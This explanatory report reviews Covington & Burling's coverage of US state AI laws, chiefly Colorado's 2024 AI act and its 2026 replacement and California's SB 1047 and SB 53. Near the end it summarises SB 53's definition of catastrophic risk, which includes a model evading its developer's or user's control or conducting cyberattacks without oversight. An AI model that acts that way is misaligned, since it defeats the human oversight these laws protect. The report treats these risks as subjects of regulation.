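# Covington & Burling's coverage of US state AI laws, including Colorado and California

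## What does Covington publish on state AI laws, and for whom?

Covington & Burling is an American law firm, founded in Washington, D.C., in 1919, that advises companies on the law and lobbies legislatures for them. Its lawyers track US state laws on artificial intelligence bill by bill on the firm's public blogs. Congress has passed no general AI statute, so a company that runs a chatbot or screens job applicants with software finds most of its AI-specific obligations in state laws, which vary from state to state.

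The blogs are free, but the firm writes them mainly for people at such companies. In September 2025, it used one of the blogs, Inside Global Tech, to advertise a briefing for legal teams, government affairs professionals and business leaders at technology companies.

### The blogs and what they carry

Covington publishes much of its writing on AI in *Inside Global Tech*, which covers state law among other subjects. In early July 2026, its latest posts included one on Illinois's new law for frontier models (the most powerful general-purpose systems), as well as posts on Singapore's framework for AI agents, a British plan to keep under-16s off social media, an EU proposal on cloud computing and a California decision on internet telephony. *Global Policy Watch* covers legislation and public policy more broadly, and *Inside Privacy* covers data protection. The division is loose, so a reader who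 follows only one of the three will miss some of the coverage.

Many posts summarise a single law. Inside Global Tech summarised SB 205, the bill that became the Colorado AI Act, after the Colorado House passed it on May 8, 2024, and before Governor Jared Polis had indicated whether he would sign it. The post covers what developers (who build AI systems) must disclose, what deployers (who use them) must assess, and what both must report to the state. Other posts compare bills across states. A 2026 post on Inside Global Tech covers personalized algorithmic pricing, in which software sets a price for the individual customer. It reports more than 40 bills in at least 24 states, already more than in all of 2025.

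The periodic round-up, now called the "U.S. Tech Legislative & Regulatory Update", covers AI, connected and automated vehicles, and the Internet of Things. The issues on Inside Global Tech's *Autonomous Vehicles* topic page open with Congress and consist of short entries that link to longer posts. In 2025, a first-quarter issue was followed by a mid-year one that also covered cryptocurrencies, while 2026 has had an issue for each of its first three quarters. Inside Privacy's *U.S. Tech Legislative, Regulatory & Litigation Update* (2024) says that some of the developments it lists "provide industry with the opportunity for participation and comment", so the update also shows companies where they can lobby.

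### The authors and their clients

The main authors on state AI law are Matthew Shapanka, August Gweon, Jennifer Johnson, Jayne Ponder and Micaela McMurrough. Johnson works on communications and technology law, Ponder on privacy, and McMurrough on litigation and cybersecurity. Shapanka and Gweon have the closest connection to state legislatures, and Inside Global Tech openly describes it in their biographies under the May 2024 post.

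Shapanka leads the firm's state public policy practice and manages multistate lobbying campaigns. He has represented "major technology companies" on compliance with state rules on AI, autonomous vehicles and political advertising across dozens of jurisdictions. He says he secured a last-minute amendment to a 2023 California bill on money transmitters for a financial technology client. According to an older biography on Inside Privacy, he has also drafted dozens of bills and amendments introduced in Congress and state legislatures. Before returning to the firm, he was chief counsel to the Senate Rules Committee under Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Gweon advises companies on the Colorado AI Act and on state laws about chatbots, AI-generated content and foundation models. His work includes "AI public policy advocacy and rulemaking".

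The people who summarise these laws also earn fees from companies that the laws bind, and sometimes try to change the laws for them. This is probably not much of a concern for plain statements of what a statute requires. Anyone can check the summary against the bill, and a client who missed a 90-day reporting deadline because of a careless post would have good reason to find another firm. The firm's interest could more easily affect which subjects it covers, what it emphasises and what it leaves out. The Colorado post presents the bill as a list of company duties, and includes the consumer's right to correct data or appeal a decision among the things deployers must provide. It does not discuss whether the duties would reduce discrimination. It also names no client, so an outsider cannot tell whether the firm was representing anyone on the bill.

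Open advocacy also appears on the same blog, though the clearest case concerns cars. A 2026 post on federal vehicle safety, which Inside Global Tech excerpts, describes "a window of uncommon opportunity for industry to help shape vehicle safety rules". The Colorado post contains nothing similar. A law firm also has a commercial incentive that runs counter to lobbying. It sells more advice when the rules look numerous and difficult, so it has little reason to play down a new statute.

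### Why states legislate and how they enforce

The Colorado post begins with the absence of congressional action, which still helps explain why states are writing AI laws more than two years later. US states can regulate business and protect consumers without federal permission, unless federal law overrides theirs (preemption). So far, Congress has not passed a national AI law or stopped the states from writing their own. The Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader* quotes Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, who conceded that "this body has proven that they cannot legislate on emerging technology".

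Events in the autumn of 2026 confirmed her view. McDaniel (2026) reported in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* that the House left Washington early in September and planned to return only after the November midterms. Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

State attorneys general usually enforce state AI laws. They can investigate a company, demand documents, negotiate a settlement, or go to court for an order and civil penalties. The Colorado bill made the attorney general its only enforcer. A rejected job applicant could therefore complain to the attorney general's office but not sue under the AI act, although she might still have a case under older discrimination law. Under the bill's rebuttable presumption, a company that followed the listed steps would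 count as having taken reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. These two provisions matter to a company's lawyers about as much as the duties do, because together they affect how likely the company is to have to defend a case.

When only one office can enforce a law, the law's effect also depends on that office's staff and priorities. In *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (2025), Jenner & Block told clients to expect action from California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Late in 2025, a bipartisan group of attorneys general also announced a task force with major AI developers. According to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2025), they did so out of concern that existing law was too slow for problems such as deepfakes and voice fraud.

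### Regulation by use and by capability

The May 2024 post distinguishes, near the end, between bills that would regulate AI by its use and bills that would regulate it by its technical capabilities. This distinction helps in reading nearly everything the firm has published since. Colorado's SB 205 and California's AB 2930 address discrimination by regulating the use of AI in consequential decisions, meaning decisions with a major effect on a person's access to things like a job, housing, credit or health care. California's SB 1047 takes the capabilities approach and addresses danger to public safety.

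Whether a law is based on use or capability determines which companies it covers. A use-based law covers a simple résumé-ranking program because of what an employer does with it, but doesn't cover even the most powerful model when it is used to write poems. A capability-based law covers a model because of the computing power used to train it, or a similar measure, even before anyone has put it to a particular use. Use-based laws can therefore bind thousands of employers, lenders and landlords, along with their software suppliers, while capability-based laws bind a handful of laboratories.

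Two categories were enough in May 2024, but they leave out much of what followed. *The State of State AI 2025* (2025), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank, uses three: measures specific to a use or context, measures specific to a technology, and rules on liability and accountability. These categories better accommodate laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, because such laws apply to a type of product, regardless of whether it makes decisions about the user or how large its underlying model is. The report also describes lawmakers in 2025 moving away from broad frameworks like Colorado's toward narrower disclosure rules.

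### What the 2026 updates count

Covington's lawyers counted more than 600 state bills in the first quarter of 2026 that would place requirements on private entities, and at least 35 AI laws enacted in the second quarter. The second number is smaller because it counts only enacted laws and most bills fail, so the difference doesn't indicate waning interest. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, by MultiState, a company that tracks state bills for clients, puts the average share of bills that become law at under 15 percent. At that rate, 600 bills would yield fewer than 90 laws.

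Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, reached a much larger total in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026). Brennen counted 109 AI laws enacted in 29 states by July 1, plus 28 data center laws, which are not included in that total. By the same date in 2025, 39 states had enacted 121 AI laws.

Different start dates explain some of the gap between 35 and 109, but not most of it. Brennen's count starts in January and Covington's second-quarter count starts in April. Plural Policy, another tracking company, found 19 AI laws signed in the first quarter, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026). Adding those to Covington's 35 gives 54, about half of Brennen's total. The sum is rough because the three organisations use different rules and Covington's figure is a minimum. Still, much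 of the remaining difference must come from what each counts as an AI law.

If Covington applied its first-quarter test again, it counts a law only when the law places duties on private parties, and it excludes statutes about government agencies, public schools or study commissions. *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026), a tracker from the rival firm Troutman Pepper Locke, is narrower still and leaves out government use, insurance, education, deepfakes, sexual material and election interference, among other subjects. MultiState's coverage is much broader and includes task forces, budget items, facial recognition and autonomous vehicles.

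Counts of state AI bills for the same year vary widely with the definition used. For 2025, MultiState found 1,208 bills. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted only bills aimed at the private sector and found 589, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *State AI Legislation Report* (2025) counts 210 bills that could directly or indirectly affect how private companies develop or use AI. Readers therefore need the definition to interpret any such count, including Covington's, which covers bills with "requirements for private entities."

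Like the other updates, Covington's third-quarter update for 2026 opens with Congress, including members' attention to the costs of AI. The states were more active than Congress. Illinois enacted its frontier model law on July 6, which Covington covered in a separate post. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had until September 30 to sign or veto a long list of bills. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) covers those bills. Lau and colleagues reported that Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

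### Companion chatbots in three states

Chatbot laws show why companies want comparisons of state laws. In 2025 two states, California and New York, enacted laws on companion chatbots. In the first half of 2026, by Brennen's count, legislators introduced more than 100 chatbot bills and enacted 14. Eight of the 14 were in states where Republicans hold the governorship and both legislative chambers, and six were in states where Democrats do. The early ones included HB 2225 in Washington and SB 1546 in Oregon, both Democratic-controlled states, and SB 1297 in Idaho, which Republicans control.

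The three belong to a group of chatbot laws with similar core requirements. Most of the 2026 laws build on the California and New York statutes. According to Brennen, operators have two core duties, to warn users that the chatbot is not human and to address certain risks, including self-harm and sexual content involving minors. The California statute, SB 243, was part of a package of child-safety bills. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership* (2025) lists protocols for suicide and self-harm among the package's requirements.

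An operator active in all three states mainly has to deal with the differences around that core. One difference is scope. AI Law Wiki describes Idaho's law as covering "conversational AI services", which on its face is a wider term than "companion chatbot". Whether the law covers a shop's customer-service bot depends on the statutory definition. Another difference is how the laws treat age. Brennen found that bills with Republican support were more likely to require strong age verification and parental oversight, but that tendency across many bills does not show what Idaho requires. Enforcement can differ too. Of the two 2025 models, California's lets an injured user sue, while New York's leaves enforcement to the state attorney general.

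A company that builds one product for the whole country will often adopt the strictest version of each duty, so a side-by-side comparison is more useful to it than three separate summaries. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) competes with Covington on such comparisons. It sorts the provisions of advancing chatbot bills and is revised every Thursday, far more often than a quarterly publication.

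### Connecticut, Texas and the narrower laws

Connecticut's SB 5 is an omnibus bill that spans all of these categories. The state Senate passed a 97-page version by 32 votes to 4 on April 21, 2026. AI Law Wiki's *News April 21 2026* (2026) lists its contents as AI in employment, companion chatbots, young people's social media use, frontier AI and workforce development. It was the state's third attempt at comprehensive AI legislation. Governor Ned Lamont's office had earlier raised the possibility of a veto, but he moved to "qualified support" after the sponsor, Senator James Maroney, narrowed the bill from broad oversight to specific requirements. Lamont later signed it, as Maroney announced in news carried on LexBlog. It takes effect in stages between October 1, 2026, and October 1, 2027, according to the law firm LP.

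Brennen notes that Connecticut's SB 5 adopts only one part of California and New York's approach to frontier developers, protection for employees who report wrongdoing, and leaves out risk assessments, incident reports and outside audits. A company has to check each part of SB 5 separately, because the employment provisions apply according to how AI is used, the whistleblower provision according to what a developer's models can do, and the chatbot provisions according to the type of product.

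Texas's broad AI law, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, was signed in June 2025. Baker Botts, a Texas-based firm, included it among the state laws it told clients to prepare for by January 1, 2026. The act forbids a short list of deliberate abuses, such as building an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage self-harm, whereas Colorado's 2024 act asked companies to take reasonable care against unintended discrimination. Companies therefore have much less to document under the Texas act, but the attorney general, again the only enforcer, must prove intent.

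Other states have legislated for one industry or one problem at a time. By Brennen's count, at least six laws enacted in the first half of 2026 restrict health insurers' use of AI, in Republican states such as Iowa and Democratic ones such as Washington. The usual worry is that insurers will use software to deny payment for treatment without a clinician reviewing the case. California addressed this in 2024 with SB 1120, which requires a licensed clinician to make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary.

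California's AI Transparency Act, a labelling law, requires two kinds of disclosure in AI-generated content: a manifest one, which viewers can see, and a latent one, which software can detect in the file. An amendment Newsom signed on October 13, 2025, moved the compliance date to August 2, 2026. Mayer Brown's *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law* (2025) explains that the amendment also created obligations for large online platforms, sites that host generative AI systems, and makers of cameras and other capture devices. These additions follow from a practical weakness of latent disclosures, which don't help viewers unless the platform showing the image reads them.

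## How did Covington follow Colorado's AI law from passage to repeal?

Covington's lawyers wrote their post before Governor Polis signed SB 24-205 on May 17, 2024, when the bill was not yet certain to become law. The post gives May 3 as the date of the Senate's approval, but the House then amended the bill. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the bill's official web page, shows that the Senate passed the amended version 28 to 7 on May 8.

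### The 2024 act as the post explains it

The act's central requirement was that developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems use reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, which Inside Global Tech defines as differential treatment or impacts that disfavour people based on protected classifications such as race, sex or age. A system was high-risk if it made a consequential decision or played a substantial part in making one.

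Suppose a Denver logistics company with 300 employees buys a program that ranks job applicants by reading their applications, and its recruiters interview the top 20. The vendor is the developer and the company is the deployer. The act would have covered the program because the ranking plays a substantial part in the decision. An applicant ranked 90th will not get an interview, even though the program rejects nobody by itself.

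The vendor would have had to tell the company about the program's harmful or inappropriate uses, training data, performance in evaluations and safeguards against discrimination. The company would have needed this information to meet its own duties, since an employer that buys software rarely knows what data went into it. If the vendor discovered that the program had caused discrimination, it would have had 90 days to disclose the risk to the attorney general and every known customer.

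The company had two main internal duties. It needed a risk management policy and programme that were reasonable in light of the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework (a voluntary federal guide) or an equivalent. It also had to write an impact assessment covering the program's purpose, the data it used, any risk of discrimination and what the company had done about that risk.

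Before making a decision, the company had to tell applicants that it was using a high-risk system and what the system was for. Rejected applicants could correct errors in their personal data, such as a missing qualification, and appeal. The appeal had to allow for human review if technically feasible. If the company discovered discrimination, it had 90 days to notify the attorney general.

Even if the company did all this, the attorney general could rebut the presumption of reasonable care by showing, for example, that the company had ignored the result of its impact assessment.

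### Where the post and the signed act differ

The post's clearest error is about when impact assessments are due. It says that deployers must conduct them for each system in use and "at least 90 days after" a substantial modification. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), the signed text, requires an assessment "at least annually and within ninety days after" such a modification. The post presents a deadline as a waiting period and omits the annual assessment. If the vendor released a substantially modified version on March 1, the logistics company would have had until May 30 to assess it, but a personnel manager who relied on the post might have thought May 30 was the earliest date to do so.

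The post also makes a smaller error about public statements. The act required both developers and deployers to publish a summary of their high-risk systems and of how they managed the risk of discrimination. The post says that both had to update it within 90 days of modifying a system, but that deadline applied only to developers. Deployers had to update their statements "periodically".

The post's omissions matter more than its second error. It never gives the act's start date, February 1, 2026, which companies would want to know first. It also doesn't say that a deployer with fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees needed no risk programme, impact assessment or website statement if it did not train the system on its own data, used it as the developer intended and made the developer's impact assessment available to consumers. The post also omits the special treatment of banks and insurers,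 and the defence for a company that found and fixed its own violation while following a recognised risk framework.

The post's definition of algorithmic discrimination also omits two qualifications. The act covered only *unlawful* differential treatment or impact, and it excluded using a system solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". That exclusion became important in 2026, though it had looked like a technical detail in 2024.

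The post accurately describes the main structure of the act, including who owed which duties to whom. Its mistake about 90 days could not have caused anyone to miss a deadline in 2024, because the first deadline was more than 20 months away, but the post would have been a poor compliance checklist in 2026.

### Reservations, delay and a new draft

Polis signed the act "with reservations", as the National Law Review's *All Eyes on AI* (2024) reported, and invited Congress to replace it with a national scheme, but Congress did not do so.

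Colorado's legislators tried and failed to pare the act down in the spring of 2025. In *Colorado Legislature Passes New AI Regulation* (2024), an alert updated in May 2025, the law firm Faegre Drinker told companies that the act would probably take effect in its original form in February 2026. But at a special session in August 2025, legislators passed SB 25B-004, which delayed the start by five months, to June 30, 2026. The delay left the act's duties largely unchanged, according to Werner's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024, later updated).

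On March 17, 2026, Polis put forward a draft replacement. The Colorado AI Policy Work Group's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026) proposed to repeal the entire 2024 act and start again with a new term, automated decision-making technology (ADMT). According to a comparison on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, the final law kept much of the draft. Like the draft, it lets lenders combine the new notices with those that federal credit law already requires, makes companies keep records for three years and leaves details to the attorney general.

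### The lawsuit and the repeal

In April 2026, xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, sued in federal court to block the 2024 act. The Justice Department, which had a task force for such cases under President Trump's December 2025 executive order, intervened on April 24. It argued that the act violated equal protection, the constitutional rule that limits government's power to treat people differently based on characteristics such as race or sex.

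The diversity exclusion is the part of the act most vulnerable to that argument. If the logistics company had used an AI system solely to bring in more applicants from a group that had suffered discrimination, the exclusion would have kept the result from counting as algorithmic discrimination. Critics could say that the state was forbidding some distinctions by race and approving others. Defenders could reasonably answer that the exclusion only limited a new state duty, and that federal and state discrimination law still applied. Covington's post does not mention the exclusion, so a reader who knew the act only through the post would not have anticipated the argument.

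On April 27 the court halted enforcement. Covington described the order as a stay, while *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) called it a temporary restraining order. A judge normally grants a contested restraining order only after a preliminary look at the strength of the challenger's case, but the parties can agree to a stay for convenience. The order is therefore weak evidence that xAI would have won.

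The legislature then moved quickly. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology legislation, lists SB 26-189 as under deliberation on May 1 and passed by the General Assembly on May 12. Polis signed it on May 14, and CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* described its bipartisan support as broad. Senator Robert Rodriguez, a sponsor of the 2024 act, also sponsored its replacement. Polis's draft was already public when xAI sued, so the lawsuit may have hurried the legislators but was not the source of the idea.

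In practice, the 2024 act was repealed before it took effect, as most accounts say. Read literally, however, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) left the act's duties formally in force for six months. It does not postpone the old act's start date of June 30, 2026, and it takes effect only on January 1, 2027, apart from a few provisions such as the deadlines for the attorney general's rules. This probably explains why Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler told its clients, that he would not enforce the original law that summer. Nobody else could enforce it, so his assurance was sufficient for most purposes.

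### The two laws compared

The table follows the two signed texts.

| Subject | 2024 act (SB 24-205) | 2026 law (SB 26-189) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in it | ADMT whose output is more than a trivial factor in a consequential decision and affects the outcome |
| General duty | Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | None; existing discrimination law applies |
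| Developer's information for deployers | Uses, training data, limitations, evaluations, steps against bias, monitoring | Uses, categories of training data, limitations, instructions for use and human review, notice of material updates |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days, from developers and deployers | None |
| Risk management programme | Required | None |
| Impact assessment | On deployment, every year, and within 90 days of a substantial modification | None; deployers keep compliance records for three years |
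| Notice before a decision | To the consumer directly where possible, with the system's purpose and a description | Clear notice that ADMT is in use; a prominent public posting is enough |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Principal reasons, the system's contribution, types and sources of data | Within 30 days: a description of the decision and of the ADMT's role, and a way to request more |
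| Correction | Incorrect personal data | Factually incorrect or materially inaccurate personal data, but not opinions, predictions or scores |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Deployers with fewer than 50 employees | Partly exempt, on conditions | No exemption for size |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only; defence for companies that cure violations and follow a recognised framework | Attorney general only; usually 60 days to cure a violation, until 2030 |

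The largest change is in the rows on risk programmes and impact assessments. The law firm Davis Polk counts both, along with the duty of care, among the most controversial parts of the old act. The logistics company no longer has to check the ranking program for bias before using it. It can post a notice on its careers page, and it must explain a rejection only when the program influenced it.

The applicant may also get a less detailed explanation under the 2026 law. The 2024 act would have entitled her to the principal reasons for her rejection. The 2026 law instead requires the company to describe the decision and the program's part in it, and she can then ask for the program's name and version, its developer, and the kinds and sources of data it used. She may learn that a ranking counted against her without learning why she ranked 90th. If the program misread her employment dates, she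 can have them corrected, but she has no right to have the score corrected.

The new law is stricter in places. It defines meaningful human review, which the old act did not. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, consider the relevant evidence, and not simply default to the program's output. A recruiter who glances at the rank and confirms it would fail that test. But the new law's "commercially reasonable" standard gives the company more room to refuse a review than the old act's "technically feasible" standard did. A person could technically review almost any hiring decision, but a company with 5,000 rejected applicants could plausibly argue that reviewing each one costs too much.

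The new law also covers who pays when a system bought from a vendor discriminates, which the old law left to general law. An applicant can still sue under the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, and if both the vendor and the employer are at fault, the court divides the blame between them. A contract that shifts a party's liability for its own discriminatory acts onto the other party is void. Holland & Knight (2026) advised an immediate review of contracts with AI vendors for this reason. Vendors often insist on such clauses, and an employer that has signed one may now have more protection than its contract suggests.

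### For and against the narrowing

Technology companies had said that the 2024 act would lead firms to avoid doing business in Colorado. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes several years of negotiation between people with that concern and people who wanted more consumer protection. The prediction was never tested because no one enforced the act. The objection to cost was stronger. An employer with ten covered systems would have faced recurring assessments for all of them, although one assessment could cover a group of comparable systems. The work would have been the same whether or not any system was biased. Because the presumption depended on completing the listed steps, companies also had a reason to focus on documents they could show the attorney general.

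The case for regretting the repeal is that discrimination by software shows up only when someone compares many applicants. If a ranking program marks down women who took time out for children, a rejected applicant cannot tell this from her own rejection, however clearly the company explains it. The 2024 act required deployers to look for such patterns through impact assessments and a yearly review of each system. The 2026 law does not require anyone to look for them. A lawsuit under older discrimination law can uncover the pattern, but only after someone suspects it and can afford to sue.

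That seems to me the more serious loss, and better explanations for individuals do not make up for it. Legislators could have kept a single test for bias and dropped much of the surrounding paperwork. Supporters of the new law can reply that vendors as well as employers are now liable, which gives both a reason to test voluntarily. Whether it does will depend on how many applicants sue.

### Rules and litigation in December 2026

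The 2026 law leaves important details to the attorney general, who must adopt rules by January 1, 2027, the day it takes effect. On August 11, his office filed draft rules for both this law and a new one on chatbots. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, highlighted proposed standards for when a system "materially influences" a decision, what companies must disclose after an adverse outcome and what human review requires. The law firm Seyfarth noted that, under the draft rules, an employer would have to suspend the adverse outcome where possible during a review, then record the reviewer's qualifications, the evidence and a written justification. The logistics company might therefore have to hold a vacancy open while a person reconsiders a rejected application.

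The Colorado Attorney General's office had planned a revised draft for September 23, according to its rulemaking page, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. It released the draft on October 6 and kept the January start. In a cover letter, the office said it would focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that such a statement does not bind future enforcement decisions, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The Chamber also wanted a narrower presumption about when a system materially influences a decision.

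Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that business groups from technology, banking and other industries complained at the October 26 public hearing about the short time to comply and conflicts with existing laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, asked for stronger rules. The Chamber's complaint about timing is fair, since companies will have weeks at best to read the final version. But the law's text has been available since May, and the basic duties to post a notice, explain an adverse outcome and offer review are clear enough to prepare for.

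No report of final rules had appeared by early December. The law takes effect on January 1. Davis Polk told clients that this depends on the attorney general finishing his rules by then, but the signed text contains no such condition. If the rules are late, companies will still have to comply with the statute, with less guidance on how to do so. The state has not budgeted for aggressive enforcement. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

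In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's lawsuit could delay the new law, and *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) still described the case as continuing on October 8. But xAI sued over the 2024 act, and the new law has neither that act's duty of care nor its diversity exclusion. The equal-protection argument therefore loses its most obvious target, and xAI would probably need new claims to stop the new law. The old act remained useful in politics. In July, two months after Polis signed its repeal, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that a federal proposal specifically mentioned it.

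### AB 2930 and HB 2094

Neither of the two similar bills that Covington followed became law. California's AB 2930, which Covington compared with Colorado's act in its May 2024 post, would also have required impact assessments, notices and disclosures for automated decision tools. When Covington wrote the post, the bill had passed the Assembly Judiciary Committee by 9 votes to 2. The full Assembly later approved it, but it died at the end of August 2024 without a final Senate vote. Virginia's legislature passed HB 2094, a bill on high-risk AI much like Colorado's, in February 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it on March 24.

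California has since regulated some of the same decisions under its consumer privacy act. Its regulations also take effect on January 1, 2027, but Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, points out that they cover a system only if it substantially replaces human decision-making, and only at businesses above certain thresholds of revenue or data. Colorado's law applies to organisations of any size, including nonprofits, and to systems that only assist human decision-making. If the logistics company opened a California office, the state's rules would not cover its program as long as recruiters there understood the rankings, weighed them against the rest of each application and had the authority to depart from them. Colorado's law would still cover the same program in Denver if the ranking affected who got an interview.

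## How did Covington explain California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and the laws that followed?

California's first attempt to regulate the most powerful AI models was SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. Covington's May 2024 post on Colorado cited the bill as an example of regulation by capability. SB 1047 never became law, and its failure explains much of what is missing from California's present law.

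### SB 1047 and the veto

Early drafts of SB 1047 would have made developers test a model before release and certify that it "lacks hazardous capabilities", according to Lima-Strong (2025) in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*. The version that reached the governor would instead have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and to write a safety and security protocol. According to Gibson Dunn's *Regulating the Future*, the protocol had to explain how the company would test for unreasonable risk and when it would shut the model down completely, in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed it. An independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers could not have released a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical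 harm.

Covington's October 2025 post on SB 53 describes SB 1047 in one sentence, which mentions third-party audits and "full shutdown" safeguards but not the duty of care or the ban on releasing dangerous models. The legislature passed SB 1047 and Newsom vetoed it in the third quarter of 2024. Inside Privacy's update for that quarter covers an Illinois law on AI in employment and Colorado's rulemaking in its state section but doesn't mention SB 1047, the most contested state AI bill of the year.

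Industry groups argued that SB 1047 would stifle innovation. Eight of California's members of Congress also intervened, an unusual step on a state bill, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, saying that a law covering only the most advanced models "could give the public a false sense of security". Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only the most advanced models and is equally open to that objection. He probably accepted it because it demands much less of developers.

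### From the working group to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state supreme court. Its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), takes no position on any particular bill. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) summarises its recommendations: public disclosure of safety practices, third-party risk assessments, whistleblower protection and mandatory reporting of a narrow set of harmful events. The group also wanted legal protection for outside researchers who test models, similar to what cybersecurity testers have.

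According to Covington, SB 53 was mainly a whistleblower bill when the report came out in June 2025. On July 9, Wiener announced its expansion in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, drawing on the group's recommendations. Legislators then softened the bill. Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to the Legislature's analysis. A California Assembly committee had earlier set the revenue threshold for "large" developers at $100 million, but the final law set it at $500 million.

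Covington's October post describes SB 53 as largely adopting the working group's recommendations. This is fair on disclosure and incident reporting but overstates the match on the rest. The act makes large developers describe how they use third-party assessors, but doesn't require them to use any. The group had also warned against thresholds based on a developer's characteristics, such as its headcount, because they could miss important companies. It preferred thresholds based on training compute, the computing power used to train a model. SB 53 uses compute to decide who is a frontier developer, but applies its main duties only to those with high revenue.

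### What SB 53 requires

McMurrough, Shapanka and Gweon (2025) give Covington's fullest account in *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation*, published on October 3, four days after Newsom signed SB 53. They explain that the act, formally named the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA), applies from January 1, 2026, to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual gross revenue above $500 million are large frontier developers and have additional duties.

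Large developers must publish a frontier AI framework that sets out how they identify and manage catastrophic risks. It must cover the capability levels at which a model could become dangerous, the safeguards that apply at those levels, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the developer's response to incidents. Developers must review the framework every year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

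Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. For smaller developers, the report is short and includes the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators took part.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. The post omits the requirement that the harm arise from a single incident, which excludes cases such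 as a model helping thousands of separate fraudsters steal $1 billion between them.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The act also protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation of the act, and lets them sue over retaliation. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. McMurrough and colleagues note that the act sets no express penalty for a smaller developer that breaks the disclosure and reporting rules.

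### No express duty to assess, and no ban

Most usefully, the post points out that the act "does not expressly require" large developers to assess catastrophic risk, and that it doesn't prohibit them from releasing models that may be catastrophically dangerous. A California Assembly analysis from September 2025 supports this reading, saying that the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage such risks.

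However, the statutory text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. Suppose a company's framework promises to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and to hold back any model that fails until it has working safeguards. The company breaks the law if it skips the test or releases a model that failed without adding those safeguards. If the framework promises only to take test results into account, the same release may be lawful.

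The act therefore makes voluntary promises enforceable but leaves companies free to promise less. Publishing the frameworks limits this freedom somewhat, because customers, journalists and competitors can see when a company weakens its own. The fine adds little pressure on the largest companies, since $1 million is 0.05 percent of annual revenue for a company that makes $2 billion a year.

### Does "internal use" mean updates?

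Large developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from "internal use" of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The act doesn't define "internal use", but McMurrough and colleagues suggest that it "may be referring to updates or modifications to a frontier model".

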